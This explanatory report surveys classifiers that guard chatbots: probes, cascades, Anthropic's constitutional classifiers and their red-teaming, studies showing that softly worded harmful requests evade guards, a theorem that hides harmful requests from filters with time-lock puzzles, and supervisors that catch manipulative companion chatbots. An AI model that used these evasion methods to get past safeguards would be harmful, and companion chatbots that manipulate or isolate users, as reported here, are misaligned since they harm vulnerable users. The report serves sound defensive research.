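To judge a whole prompt, a probe has to combine thousands of token scores into one. Averaging them works poorly for very long prompts, because a single harmful sentence barely changes the average. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. Taking the highest score instead catches nearly all of them, but some probes of this type also flagged between 44% and 82% of harmless long prompts, because among hundreds of thousands of tokens there is usually one that looks suspicious. The probe the team selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens, giving more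 weight to the tokens that matter most, and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

The team could have trained an ordinary probe on long prompts, but that would have cost 22 times as much. It also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 designs. The best one performed about as well as the team's own. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.6%, close to the 2.0% of a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google used these findings when it added probes to its public Gemini services.

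Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker has less control over a model's internal state than over its words. The Gemini results give this limited support. When another model rewrote harmful requests to avoid detection, the selected probe missed 42% of them and the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The probe did better on a collection of known jailbreaks, missing 2.4% while Flash missed 8.7%. Both sets concern cyberattacks, so the results may differ for weapons.

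### Scoring a reply while the model writes it

When users read a reply as the model writes it, a guard has to judge unfinished text. *SentGuard* (2026) compares three schedules. A guard that runs after every token can react immediately, but it must run very often and judge incomplete sentences. A guard that runs at the end has the full context, but it is too late to keep harmful text from the user. SentGuard runs after each sentence. The chatbot keeps writing during each check, and users see only the sentences that have passed, so they read slightly behind the model.

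Probes and some text guards can score every token efficiently because they keep their earlier results and process only what is new. The Qwen Team made a streaming version of its guard that works this way and scores around two points lower than the version that reads complete replies. In 86% of test replies, the first token it flagged was in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the first unsafe one. It was slower on text that included the chatbot's preliminary reasoning, detecting the problem within 128 tokens in about two-thirds of cases.

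Scoring every token creates many more chances for a false alarm. *NExT-Guard* (2026) states the usual rule for its comparisons, which is that a reply counts as unsafe if the guard flags it at any point. Suppose each harmless token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting off the guard, independently of the others. A harmless 500-token reply would then have about a 5% chance of being flagged. The true figure is lower because neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores, but one wrongly flagged token could still cut off a good answer.

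Developers therefore require more than one suspicious token. Qwen's streaming guard fires only if two in a row look harmful. Anthropic's probe keeps a running average:

smoothed score = α × new score + (1 − α) × previous smoothed score

The constant α sets how quickly the average responds. The table uses invented raw scores, an α of 0.5, a starting value of 0 and a threshold of 2. Reply A is a history lesson that names a nerve gas once, and reply B begins to explain how to make the gas.

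| Token | A: raw | A: smoothed | B: raw | B: smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| 2 | −4 | −3 | −4 | −3 |
| 3 | +5 | 1 | +5 | 1 |
| 4 | −4 | −1.5 | +5 | 3 |
| 5 | −4 | −2.75 | +5 | 4 |

Without smoothing, both replies would cross the threshold at the third token, but with it only reply B crosses, at the fourth. The probe has to store only one number between tokens. Cunningham and colleagues found that averaging over about 16 tokens in training worked best, and that averaging over more tokens made the probe worse.

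Streaming classifiers are difficult to train because the labels usually apply to whole exchanges. Two replies may begin with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns to weapons. Ordinary training would label that paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so the classifier would learn to score it 0.5 in both.

The Qwen Team dealt with this by locating the point where a reply becomes unsafe. It cut each harmful reply after every token and had several models continue from there. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, and a separate model also classified the text so far as unsafe, the team labeled that token and all later ones harmful.

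Cunningham and colleagues kept the labels for whole exchanges but changed how much each token counts. They weighted each token in proportion to e^z̄, where z̄ is its smoothed raw score, so tokens with low scores count for almost nothing. The probe can then score the shared opening as harmless with little penalty, provided that it gives high scores once the harmful part begins. In a harmless exchange, any high score gets a large weight and therefore a large penalty. This suits streaming, where one false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

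### What a cascade costs

A cascade runs its expensive classifier only on the exchanges that the cheap one escalates, so its average cost per exchange is:

cost = first-stage cost + (escalated share × second-stage cost)

In one of the cascades that Cunningham and colleagues built, both stages were text classifiers. The first cost about a third as much to run as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs:

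1/3 + (0.10 × 1) ≈ 0.43

This is less than half the price of running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of it, so the best way to save more is to make the first stage cheaper. A probe costs almost nothing, and the one in the final system escalated about 5.5% of traffic:

0 + (0.055 × 1) = 0.055

That is about an eighth of 0.43, which agrees with the eightfold saving that the team reports.

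A cascade can miss anything its first stage fails to escalate. If the first stage escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Developers therefore set the first stage's threshold low and accept many false alarms there. OpenAI's first stage checks for a subject, so it would probably escalate every question about overdoses, including the nurse's. Anthropic's checks for signs of a jailbreak, so it should escalate fewer ordinary questions.

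Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on their probe's score. The probe passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Escalating 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. The margins of error are wide, but this method clearly needs far fewer calls to Flash than checking every prompt with it.

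### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more about its classifiers than most companies have about theirs. Its "constitutional classifiers" protect against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named after a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects written in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, for example, the list forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry.

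Sharma and colleagues used this list to produce training data for the first version. A language model that had not been trained to refuse wrote requests on each subject, followed by harmless and harmful replies. Programs then translated and paraphrased these texts and combined them with known attack styles. Another model invented further attacks, and contractors supplied ordinary harmless text. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new data without waiting for real examples of misuse. The permitted subjects are as important as the forbidden ones because they limit over-refusal.

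The first version had one classifier for the user's input and another for the reply. The reply classifier re-estimated after each token how likely the complete reply was to be harmful, and stopped the reply if the estimate exceeded a threshold.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype (red teaming) and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get it to answer ten questions about weapons. About 183 people took an active part. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants spent between about 3,200 and 7,400 hours on the attacks, which the paper summarises as "over 3,000". Nobody got all ten answers with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

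That prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product. The paper's better figures come from a later system, which used smaller classifiers and focused on chemical weapons. It raised Claude's refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and needed 23.7% more computation. In automated tests it blocked 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for Claude alone. Human red teamers did not attack this version for the paper, so the thousands of hours of human testing are not direct evidence about a system with a tolerable refusal rate.

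The Decoder reported that Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025. Anthropic has since said that its bug bounty programme for the first-generation classifiers produced one universal jailbreak.

The version of January 2026 relies on exchange classifiers, because some replies are recognisable as harmful only next to the request. The first exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers, which is why Cunningham and colleagues turned to cascades. In the final system, a linear probe watches every exchange. If its score exceeds a threshold, a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two raw scores:

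final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × text classifier

The combination beat either component alone on about 7,000 recorded attacks. It also beat a pair of text classifiers, whose scores agreed more closely with each other than with the probe's. A second control adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first, a problem known as correlated failure.

The team compared four systems. A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

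| System | Computation (old design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe (final system) | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. Most of the fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05% of traffic, came before the new architecture. When the team rebuilt the old design for this comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic. The two cascades and the exchange classifier have similar refusal rates.

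Testers found too few vulnerabilities to rank the newer systems. At the old design's rate, they would have found about four in 198,000 attempts on the final system. If attempts were independent, testers would find one or none at that rate about one time in nine by chance. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, which is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps.

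### What "no universal jailbreak" establishes

The red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the largest reward on offer was $35,000. None of them found a single method that got the system to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Such a method is therefore hard for skilled, motivated people to find in limited time. This exercise was a much stronger test than a fixed list of old attacks, because the testers could adapt to each refusal.

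Whether the testing found a universal jailbreak depends on how the term is defined. After 30 hours, one tester found a high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got answers to at least six of the eight questions. A footnote in the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a field. The attack arguably meets that definition, although it fails the stricter test used for the headline result.

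The programmer Simon Willison had already objected to the goal of the first red-teaming exercise, arguing that a method that answers only some of the questions still reveals a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues defend the goal by pointing out that a novice needs reliable help with many steps to build a weapon. If an attack gets a full answer 60% of the time and a project has ten independent steps, the chance of ten full answers is about 0.6%. But partial answers also help, and an attacker can combine several methods. The argument is convincing for novices but much weaker for experts, who may need help with only one step.

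The failure to find a universal jailbreak is also weak evidence about what better-equipped attackers could do. Participants in the bounty programme found none for the earlier cascade of two text classifiers either, but experts outside the programme found some using automated tools and substantial effort, as Cunningham and colleagues disclose in another footnote. The paper, whose results date from January 2026, does not rule out the same outcome for the final system.

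The result is also limited because it covers only questions about weapons, and a language model graded the answers. It doesn't include a recall figure for ordinary traffic, especially not for harmful requests that Claude would have answered without the classifier. It also doesn't apply to the lonely user, because her companion's reply doesn't fall under any list of forbidden subjects and she isn't trying to get past a filter.

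## What trained classifiers miss

A classifier in front of a chatbot makes a difference only when the chatbot would otherwise have answered. If the model was going to decline a request anyway, blocking it first protects nobody. Most benchmarks count every catch equally, so a classifier can earn a high score on requests that the model already refuses. Its overall recall is a weighted average:

overall recall = (refused share × recall on refused requests) + (answered share × recall on answered requests)

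In a hypothetical example, a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and answers the other 100. A classifier that catches 90% of the refused requests and 30% of the answered ones has an overall recall of 84%, but it only reduces harmful answers from 100 to 70.

### Recall on the requests that a model answers

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured this second kind of recall. A language model rewrote 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks so that each existed in three versions: an indirect one that implies its aim, a direct one that states it plainly, and a blunt one. All three ask for the same thing. Two human annotators checked a sample of 100 and confirmed this in 97% and 100% of cases.

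Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied. The model answered 12 of the 647 requests when they were blunt, 71 when they were direct and 340 when they were indirect. It refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered a softer version.

A softer request may simply be milder, in which case the model is right to answer it. To test this, two automated graders compared the answers with the original request. For 297 of the 344 requests, both graders rated at least one answer harmful. Human annotators rated at least 97% of a sample of 200 answers harmful.

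Karne then tested seven classifiers on the same requests: four text guards, two activation probes and Latent Guard, which compares the model's internal state with its average state on known harmful prompts and on known harmless ones. Karne set each threshold so that the classifier flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat. The table shows each classifier's recall on the indirect versions, and how many of the 344 requests had a wording that the classifier let through and the model answered.

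| Classifier | Recall, refused requests | Recall, answered requests | Passed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every classifier did worse on the requests that the model answers than on those it refuses. On directly worded requests, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 78% of the refused ones and only 39% of the answered ones, although its overall gap looks small. The three classifiers that read the model's internal state had the highest recall on refused requests, but on answered requests they did better only than Llama Guard 3.

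A classifier can miss many harmful requests and still have a high AUROC, a common summary score. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 on the indirect requests, yet missed more than half of those that the model answered. Lowering the threshold helps somewhat. With a false positive rate of 10%, WildGuard let through only 39 of the 344 requests, but the four guards still passed more than a third on average, and few providers could tolerate flagging one in ten ordinary messages.

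Karne's claim that a catch on a refused request "adds nothing" is a little too strong. A model that answers a request one time in ten will refuse it eight times in a row about 43% of the time, so some requests counted as refused would eventually have got an answer. Flags on refused requests can also help a provider decide which accounts to ban. But recall on answered requests is much closer to what a provider needs to know, and measuring it takes only a few thousand sampled replies and a model to judge them.

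### Explicit wording read as harm

According to Karne, both the model and the classifiers treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of requests when they were worded bluntly and 15% when the same requests were worded indirectly.

A similar pattern appears in Gemma's internal states. Karne took the average difference between these states on harmful and harmless prompts, and used it as a scale for how strongly the model represents a request as harmful. The unit is the standard deviation among ordinary prompts. Indirect requests that the model refused scored 3.1, and those it answered scored 1.2. Across the 344 requests, the score fell by an average of 3.8 units from the blunt version to the softer version that the model answered. A probe that relies on this signal will therefore tend to miss the same requests that the model does. The internal state of Qwen3Guard, a separate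 model, showed a similar decline.

These are correlations, so Karne also intervened in Qwen3Guard with a technique called steering. Karne used half of the requests to compute the average change in the guard's internal state from the indirect to the blunt version. Karne then added that change to the guard's internal state while it processed indirect requests from the other half, without changing the text. Without the addition, the guard flagged 26% of the requests that Gemma answers. It flagged 57% with a fifth of the change, 91% with half of it and 100% with all of it. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

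The change might have worked because it carried information about harm as well as wording. To test this, Karne removed the part that lay along the guard's own harm scale, and the guard still flagged 85%. Karne also computed the change from harmless requests alone, rewritten at the same three levels, and this raised the rate to 96%. This is the test's most persuasive result, because nothing in those requests was harmful. Karne treats it as consistent with the explanation, not as proof, because it comes from one intervention on one guard and a model can store information about harm in more than one place.

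### Why a second classifier added so little

A common response to a classifier that misses requests is to add another one. Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven classifiers, flagging a request if either classifier flagged it. The best pair let through 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for the best single classifier. But the pair also combined both classifiers' false alarms, flagging 1.8% of ordinary prompts. At that false-alarm rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone would have let through 116 requests. When Karne tightened the thresholds to keep each pair's false-alarm rate at 1%, the best pair let through 163, slightly more than gpt-oss-safeguard alone. All seven together let through 184.

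Karne attributes this to correlated failure, because 15 of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than chance would predict. The numbers suggest that this is only part of the reason. If two classifiers' misses were independent, the number of requests that both miss would be:

344 × (first classifier's misses ÷ 344) × (second classifier's misses ÷ 344)

For the best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, this gives 149 at the tightened thresholds. Even with fully independent errors, the pair would have beaten gpt-oss-safeguard alone by four requests. Most of the benefit disappeared because each classifier had to be made less sensitive to offset the other's false alarms. The correlation between the classifiers' errors and those of the model they protect is more damaging, because each classifier is weakest on the requests that get past the model's own training.

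Of the 21 pairs of classifiers, only one did better than the best single classifier when the two scores were averaged, and that pair let through 133 requests. Anthropic had more success combining a probe with a text classifier, but it had built both for one narrow subject, and the pair judged replies as well as requests. Combining classifiers may therefore be worthwhile when they are good at the same task for different reasons. Combined classifiers can also fail together when an attacker adapts to them.

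### Retraining and its cost in false positives

If wording is the problem, more varied training examples should help. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma answers 105 of those 197 when they are worded indirectly. Karne reset the threshold of every version of the guard so that it flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. In the table, "Harm words" refers to XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts such as questions about killing a computer process.

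| Training examples | Recall, answered requests | False positives, indirect harmless prompts | False positives, harm words | Recall, 24 other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
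| The same, plus harmless requests with harm words and a penalty | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

The guard trained on harmful requests in three wordings caught nearly everything, but it had learned to treat indirect wording itself as a sign of harm, so it flagged 16% of harmless prompts that Karne had reworded indirectly. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training data removed most of these false positives and left recall at 89%. Harm words still raised the share of harmless prompts flagged from 0.4% to more than 9%. The last version was also trained on harmless requests containing such words, and was penalised during training if its scores for harmless text moved away from the original ones. These changes reduced the rate to 4.8%, but the guard lost some recall on requests that use persuasion.

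Lowering the original guard's threshold would not have achieved these results. Even when it wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary prompts, the guard caught only 68% of the answered requests, and it also flagged 11% of the harmless prompts that contained harm words.

Adding harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones, a standard remedy for over-refusal, made the guard worse. When Karne added 1,350 of these from a public benchmark to the harmful requests in their original wording, recall on answered requests fell to about 4%. Many such examples are indirect and touch on dangerous subjects, so the guard learned to treat that style as safe. Karne concludes that any style of writing that appears under only one label becomes a shortcut for that label.

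The same training raised Llama Guard 3's recall from 5% to 90%, but the model then flagged 30% of the harmless prompts with harm words, or 13% with the extra measures. It's hard to say how these results would apply to the nurse's question about a painkiller, which is indirect, harmless and close to a dangerous subject. Neither ordinary chat prompts nor questions about computer processes are much like it.

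### How far these findings carry

Karne tested two open models, Gemma and Qwen3-32B, and found much the same pattern in both. Qwen3-32B answered 482 of the indirect requests. Of these, it answered 470 only when they were worded more softly, and the best guard let 195 of those through. Commercial chatbots may refuse more of these requests, or different ones. Every request was a single message in English. The rewriting model refused to rewrite 29 of the original requests, mostly biological ones, so the study provides little evidence about classifiers for biological weapons.

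The study's most important limit is that all seven classifiers judged the request before the chatbot replied. An exchange classifier also reads the answer, and an answer with usable instructions has to be fairly explicit, however delicately the user asked. Such a classifier would probably catch many of the cases that got past Karne's seven. The study's probes were also simple, and Karne trained them on 3,000 prompts, much less preparation than a company would give its own. Still, rewritten requests also often got past Google's more elaborate probe, so the weakness is not confined to small experiments.

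### Errors across groups and languages

Classifiers learn other shortcuts besides bluntness. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's and Amazon's, with more than five million queries from four test datasets. The services often relied on words for groups of people, such as "black", to predict hate speech. As a result, all five missed too much implicit hate speech, which uses coded language and doesn't name the group, especially when the target was LGBTQIA+ people. They also flagged too much harmless text about LGBTQIA+, Black, Jewish and Muslim people, as well as slurs that members of a group use among themselves and replies that oppose hate speech (counter-speech). OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the other three.

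People in those groups therefore get less protection and more interference. A user who asks a chatbot how to respond to an insult about her religion may have to repeat the insult, which makes her message more likely to trigger a filter than one that expresses the same contempt in coded language. The audit shows that a service can look accurate on average and still regularly fail particular people, but it dates from March 2025 and concerns hate speech, so it doesn't show how today's chatbots treat such a user.

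An average can also hide differences between languages. In Karne's collection of 10,000 ordinary prompts, 46% were in English. Suppose a guard with a 1% false positive rate flagged 0.2% of the English prompts, or about 9. The remaining 91 flags would fall on the 5,400 prompts in other languages, a rate of 1.7%. Speakers of those languages would get false alarms about eight times as often, but the published figure would still be 1%. These rates are invented, but only separate figures for each language could rule them out. Recall can also vary by language. In the Qwen Team's test, the Western guards missed most of the politically sensitive Chinese prompts. Dialects can cause similar errors, because a word that is an insult in one community may be a greeting in another, and a guard learns whichever use is more common in its labelled examples.

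### Scores on unfamiliar text

Classifiers return a score as well as a verdict, and developers would like to treat a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right. If that holds, the classifier is well calibrated. The usual measure sorts verdicts into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of verdicts) × |average confidence − share correct|

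Calibration error measures the gap between a guard's confidence and its accuracy, so a guard that is 95% confident throughout but right only 70% of the time has an error of 0.25. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that WildGuard and the first three versions of Llama Guard tended to be overconfident, although some other guards did not. On a set of adversarial prompts, the original Llama Guard had an error of 0.69, and the best of three standard corrections only reduced it to 0.59.

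A more recent approach is to train another model to estimate whether a guard's verdict is right. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested several of these estimators on 13 datasets they had not been trained on. All of them did better than assuming that the guard is always right, but they too are unreliable on unfamiliar text. The best still had an average calibration error of 0.206.

Overconfidence does the most damage in a cascade, where a first stage that is confidently wrong never calls on the second.

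The false positive rate also varies between collections of prompts. When Karne applied the thresholds set on WildChat to ordinary prompts from another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, the classifiers flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% instead of 1%. If one exchange in a thousand were harmful and recall were 90%, precision would fall from about 8% to between 2% and 4%. Resetting the thresholds for the new collection brought the false positive rate back to 1% but let more harmful requests through. WildGuard, for example, missed 258 of the 344 harmful requests, up from 177. A developer should therefore set the threshold on the chatbot's own traffic and check it again when the users or their habits change.

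### A theorem about filters

Better data and updated thresholds can reduce all these errors. But Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, some failures would remain regardless of training.

Their main theorem concerns filters that check prompts. It states that for any program that writes varied, harmless prompts, there exist a language model and a second program, about as fast as the first, whose prompts make that model produce harmful output. No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two programs' prompts apart.

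The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set but takes a fixed, long time to solve. A classic version asks for the remainder when a huge power is divided by n:

r^(2^t) mod n, where n = p × q

Here p and q are secret prime numbers. Without them, the only known way to compute the result is to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times. The steps can't run in parallel because each uses the result of the one before. Whoever chose p and q can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

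In a toy example, p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so n = 77. The slow method squares 2 ten times modulo 77 and gets 16. The shortcut divides the exponent, 2^10 = 1,024, by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60, keeps the remainder of 4, and computes 2^4, which is also 16. When the primes are hundreds of digits long and t is large, the shortcut is enormously faster.

An attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. Programs that write text normally use random numbers to choose each next word. The attacker's program uses the puzzle and the encrypted request instead, and because these look random, the resulting prompt looks like any harmless one. In the proof, the model recovers the numbers from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. A much faster filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't tell the prompt from a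 harmless one.

Ball and colleagues prove four further results, which need different assumptions:

| Filter | What the result assumes |
|---|---|
| Checks prompts, faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Checks prompts, any practical speed | One-way functions exist; the model and the attacker share a secret key |
| Checks prompts, any practical speed | Public-key encryption exists; the model has a key pair, and the attacker uses its public half |
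| Checks replies, may be slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist; neither the model nor the filter can consult whatever determines harm |
| Edits prompts before the model runs | A hidden watermark can survive the edits |

"Practical speed" means polynomial time, where the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse.

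### Whether the assumptions still hold

Nobody has proved these assumptions. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Identify ‘Master Problem’ Underlying All Cryptography* (2022) explains that one-way functions may not exist, in which case secure cryptography is impossible. Cryptographers trust particular functions because many attempts to break them have failed. In late 2026, AI models found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, so that trust is worth re-examining.

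In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture that certain problems can be solved only by trying nearly every possible answer. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (October 2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that a computer had checked OpenAI's proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The theorems about filters don't depend on the hypothesis. They need problems that take more than polynomial time, and the refutation still allows for problems that take more than polynomial but less than exponential time. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis, said in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that the result was not a security threat, though extensions of it might require stronger encryption.

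The findings announced in December are more relevant. OpenAI and Anthropic jointly said that unreleased models had exposed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the systems. The classic time-lock puzzle uses the same kind of number as RSA, a widely used encryption method. If someone could find p and q quickly, a filter could take the shortcut too, and this version of the main theorem would fail. HeadTopics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography* cites an NBC News report that the flaws affect two elliptic curves, which belong to a different family of methods, and not RSA. It also quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, as telling people to assume that RSA was affected. A large quantum computer would break the RSA-based puzzle in any case.

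Other time-lock puzzles use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and are supposed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's lattice papers of November 2026 describe a quantum attack on some lattices with extra mathematical structure. thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* quotes a panel of cryptographers who regard the papers as evidence in favour of lattices without that structure. Puzzles that use those lattices therefore look no weaker than before.

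On the evidence so far, the general assumptions hold, and the RSA version of the puzzle is the most vulnerable. The result about secret keys is the safest. In its simplest form, the model and the attacker share a random key as long as the message and use it once to hide a single harmful prompt. This form relies on no unproved assumption, so no discovery in cryptography could overturn it.

### What the theorem means for real filters

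The theorem shows only that there is a model no fast filter can protect. That model searches its users' word choices for puzzles and solves them, so the proof doesn't cover a chatbot that doesn't do this. Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). This is a fair warning for a company that runs a model from a supplier it doesn't trust, but it applies much less to a provider that trained the model itself and wants to stop ordinary users from getting dangerous instructions.

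The result about replies applies only where harm is hard to recognise, as with a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Ball and colleagues accept that filtering is easy when harmful output is easy to identify, and in their main construction the hidden request may well produce an openly harmful answer. An exchange classifier could catch that answer even though the prompt showed no sign of harm. A model that was secretly cooperating with the user could presumably disguise its reply too, but that cooperation would be a more serious problem for the provider than a weak filter.

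Activation probes also fall partly outside the theorem, which covers filters without full access to the model's internals. Once the model has decrypted the request, its internal state should contain some trace of the request, which a probe might find. This gives some support to the paper's conclusion that safety can't come entirely from outside the model. But as Karne's results illustrate, access to the internals is not enough if the model's internal state doesn't reflect the harm.

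The theorem also gives no error rates, so a developer can't use it to estimate how often a filter will fail. Karne's guards failed on plain English, without any cryptography, and retraining could largely correct the causes. The main theorem wouldn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but such a filter would cost about as much to run as the model, and somebody would have to make sure the filter itself was safe, as with any supervisory agent.

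## Supervisory agents that warn the user or advise the chatbot

A classifier's developer decides in advance what each verdict will trigger, whereas a supervisory agent can make part of that decision when a problem arises. It can follow a conversation over many turns, explain what is going wrong, and choose among several responses. If it suspects that the lonely user is withdrawing from her friends, it might warn her, suggest that the companion ask about them, or wait for another sign.

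Some classifiers share these abilities. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads the conversation that led to a reply, and gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning. But both return only a verdict, so the reasoning can't shape the response unless a developer builds another component to use it.

SHIELD is a borderline case between a trained classifier and a supervisory agent. It writes its own warnings, which can give a reason, but it can take no other action. Ben-Zion and colleagues tested it on single exchanges, where it did a classifier's job, so their results don't show how well it follows a conversation.

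### SHIELD's results and its false alarms

Besides social isolation, SHIELD's prompt covers four other kinds of behaviour: emotional over-attachment, where the companion claims to have real feelings or presents itself as irreplaceable; violations of consent and boundaries; roleplay of abuse or crime; and manipulative engagement, such as making users feel guilty to prolong a chat. Real companions do some of these things. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users describe companions that claimed to need them and told them that family or friends would not understand. The Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports on a study that found companion apps use a surprising variety of tactics to keep users chatting when they say goodbye.

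Ben-Zion and colleagues used language models to generate 18 test prompts for each of the five categories, added 10 technical questions, and sent all 100 to five chatbots. Two requests failed, which left 498 replies. A clinician judged 64 of them inappropriate. SHIELD flagged 38 of these, missed 26, and wrongly flagged 22 of 433 appropriate replies.

The paper's main result is that concerning content fell from 12.9% to 5.2%. These figures are the 64 inappropriate replies and the 26 that SHIELD missed, as shares of 498. The second figure leaves out every flagged reply, although SHIELD keeps the reply on the screen and adds a warning. The study had no users, so it can't show whether someone who reads both the reply and the warning is better off.

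SHIELD's precision of 63% would also fall in ordinary use, where concerning replies are probably rarer than in the test. If they made up 1% of 10,000 replies, SHIELD would give about 59 correct warnings and 503 false ones:

precision = 59 ÷ (59 + 503) ≈ 10%

Most of the false alarms in the test came from one chatbot, Gemma 3 1B, a very small model. On the other four chatbots, SHIELD wrongly flagged between 2% and 3% of appropriate replies, so its precision at the same base rate would be nearly one in five. That is still low for a warning that a user's companion may be manipulating her.

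SHIELD's recall depended heavily on the prompt and the model. It was 59% with full definitions of the five categories and 30% when the prompt only named them. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the supervisor, recall was 45%. Llama Guard 4, a trained classifier, flagged nothing in the same role. Its training covered a different set of harms, and the new prompt evidently did not override that training. Classifiers may still be capable of the task. Ben-Zion and colleagues suggest training a model specifically for it, which might well work better than a prompt.

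A test of single exchanges can also miss failures that develop later in a conversation. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) used 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. When the teenager pushed back against an answer, the chatbots overstepped limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse more often, by 10 to 12 percentage points. A supervisor that checked only the first answer would have missed these failures.

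### EmoGuard: advice that the user doesn't see

EmoGuard, the supervisory component in *EmoAgent*, advises the companion chatbot without interrupting the user. Its Emotion Watcher looks for distress in the conversation, its Thought Refiner looks for distorted or contradictory reasoning by the user, and its Dialog Guide suggests how the companion could respond. A fourth module, the Manager, combines their findings into one piece of advice. The companion then continues in character. In one example, a harsh, domineering character keeps its personality but drops the dismissive language.

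To avoid risk to real people, the researchers tested EmoGuard on simulated patients. Each was GPT-4o playing a person with depression, delusions or psychosis, based on a profile of the kind that cognitive behavioural therapists use. The simulated patient filled in a standard psychological questionnaire, talked to a character on Character.AI for ten rounds, and filled in the questionnaire again with the chat history as input. The deterioration rate is the share of conversations after which the score was worse:

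deterioration rate = conversations with a higher final score ÷ all conversations

The researchers first measured this rate without EmoGuard, using four popular characters in two conversational styles, "Meow" (quick and witty) and "Roar" (fast, with more strategic reasoning).

| Simulated condition | Deterioration, Meow | Deterioration, Roar |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 34.4% | 44.8% |
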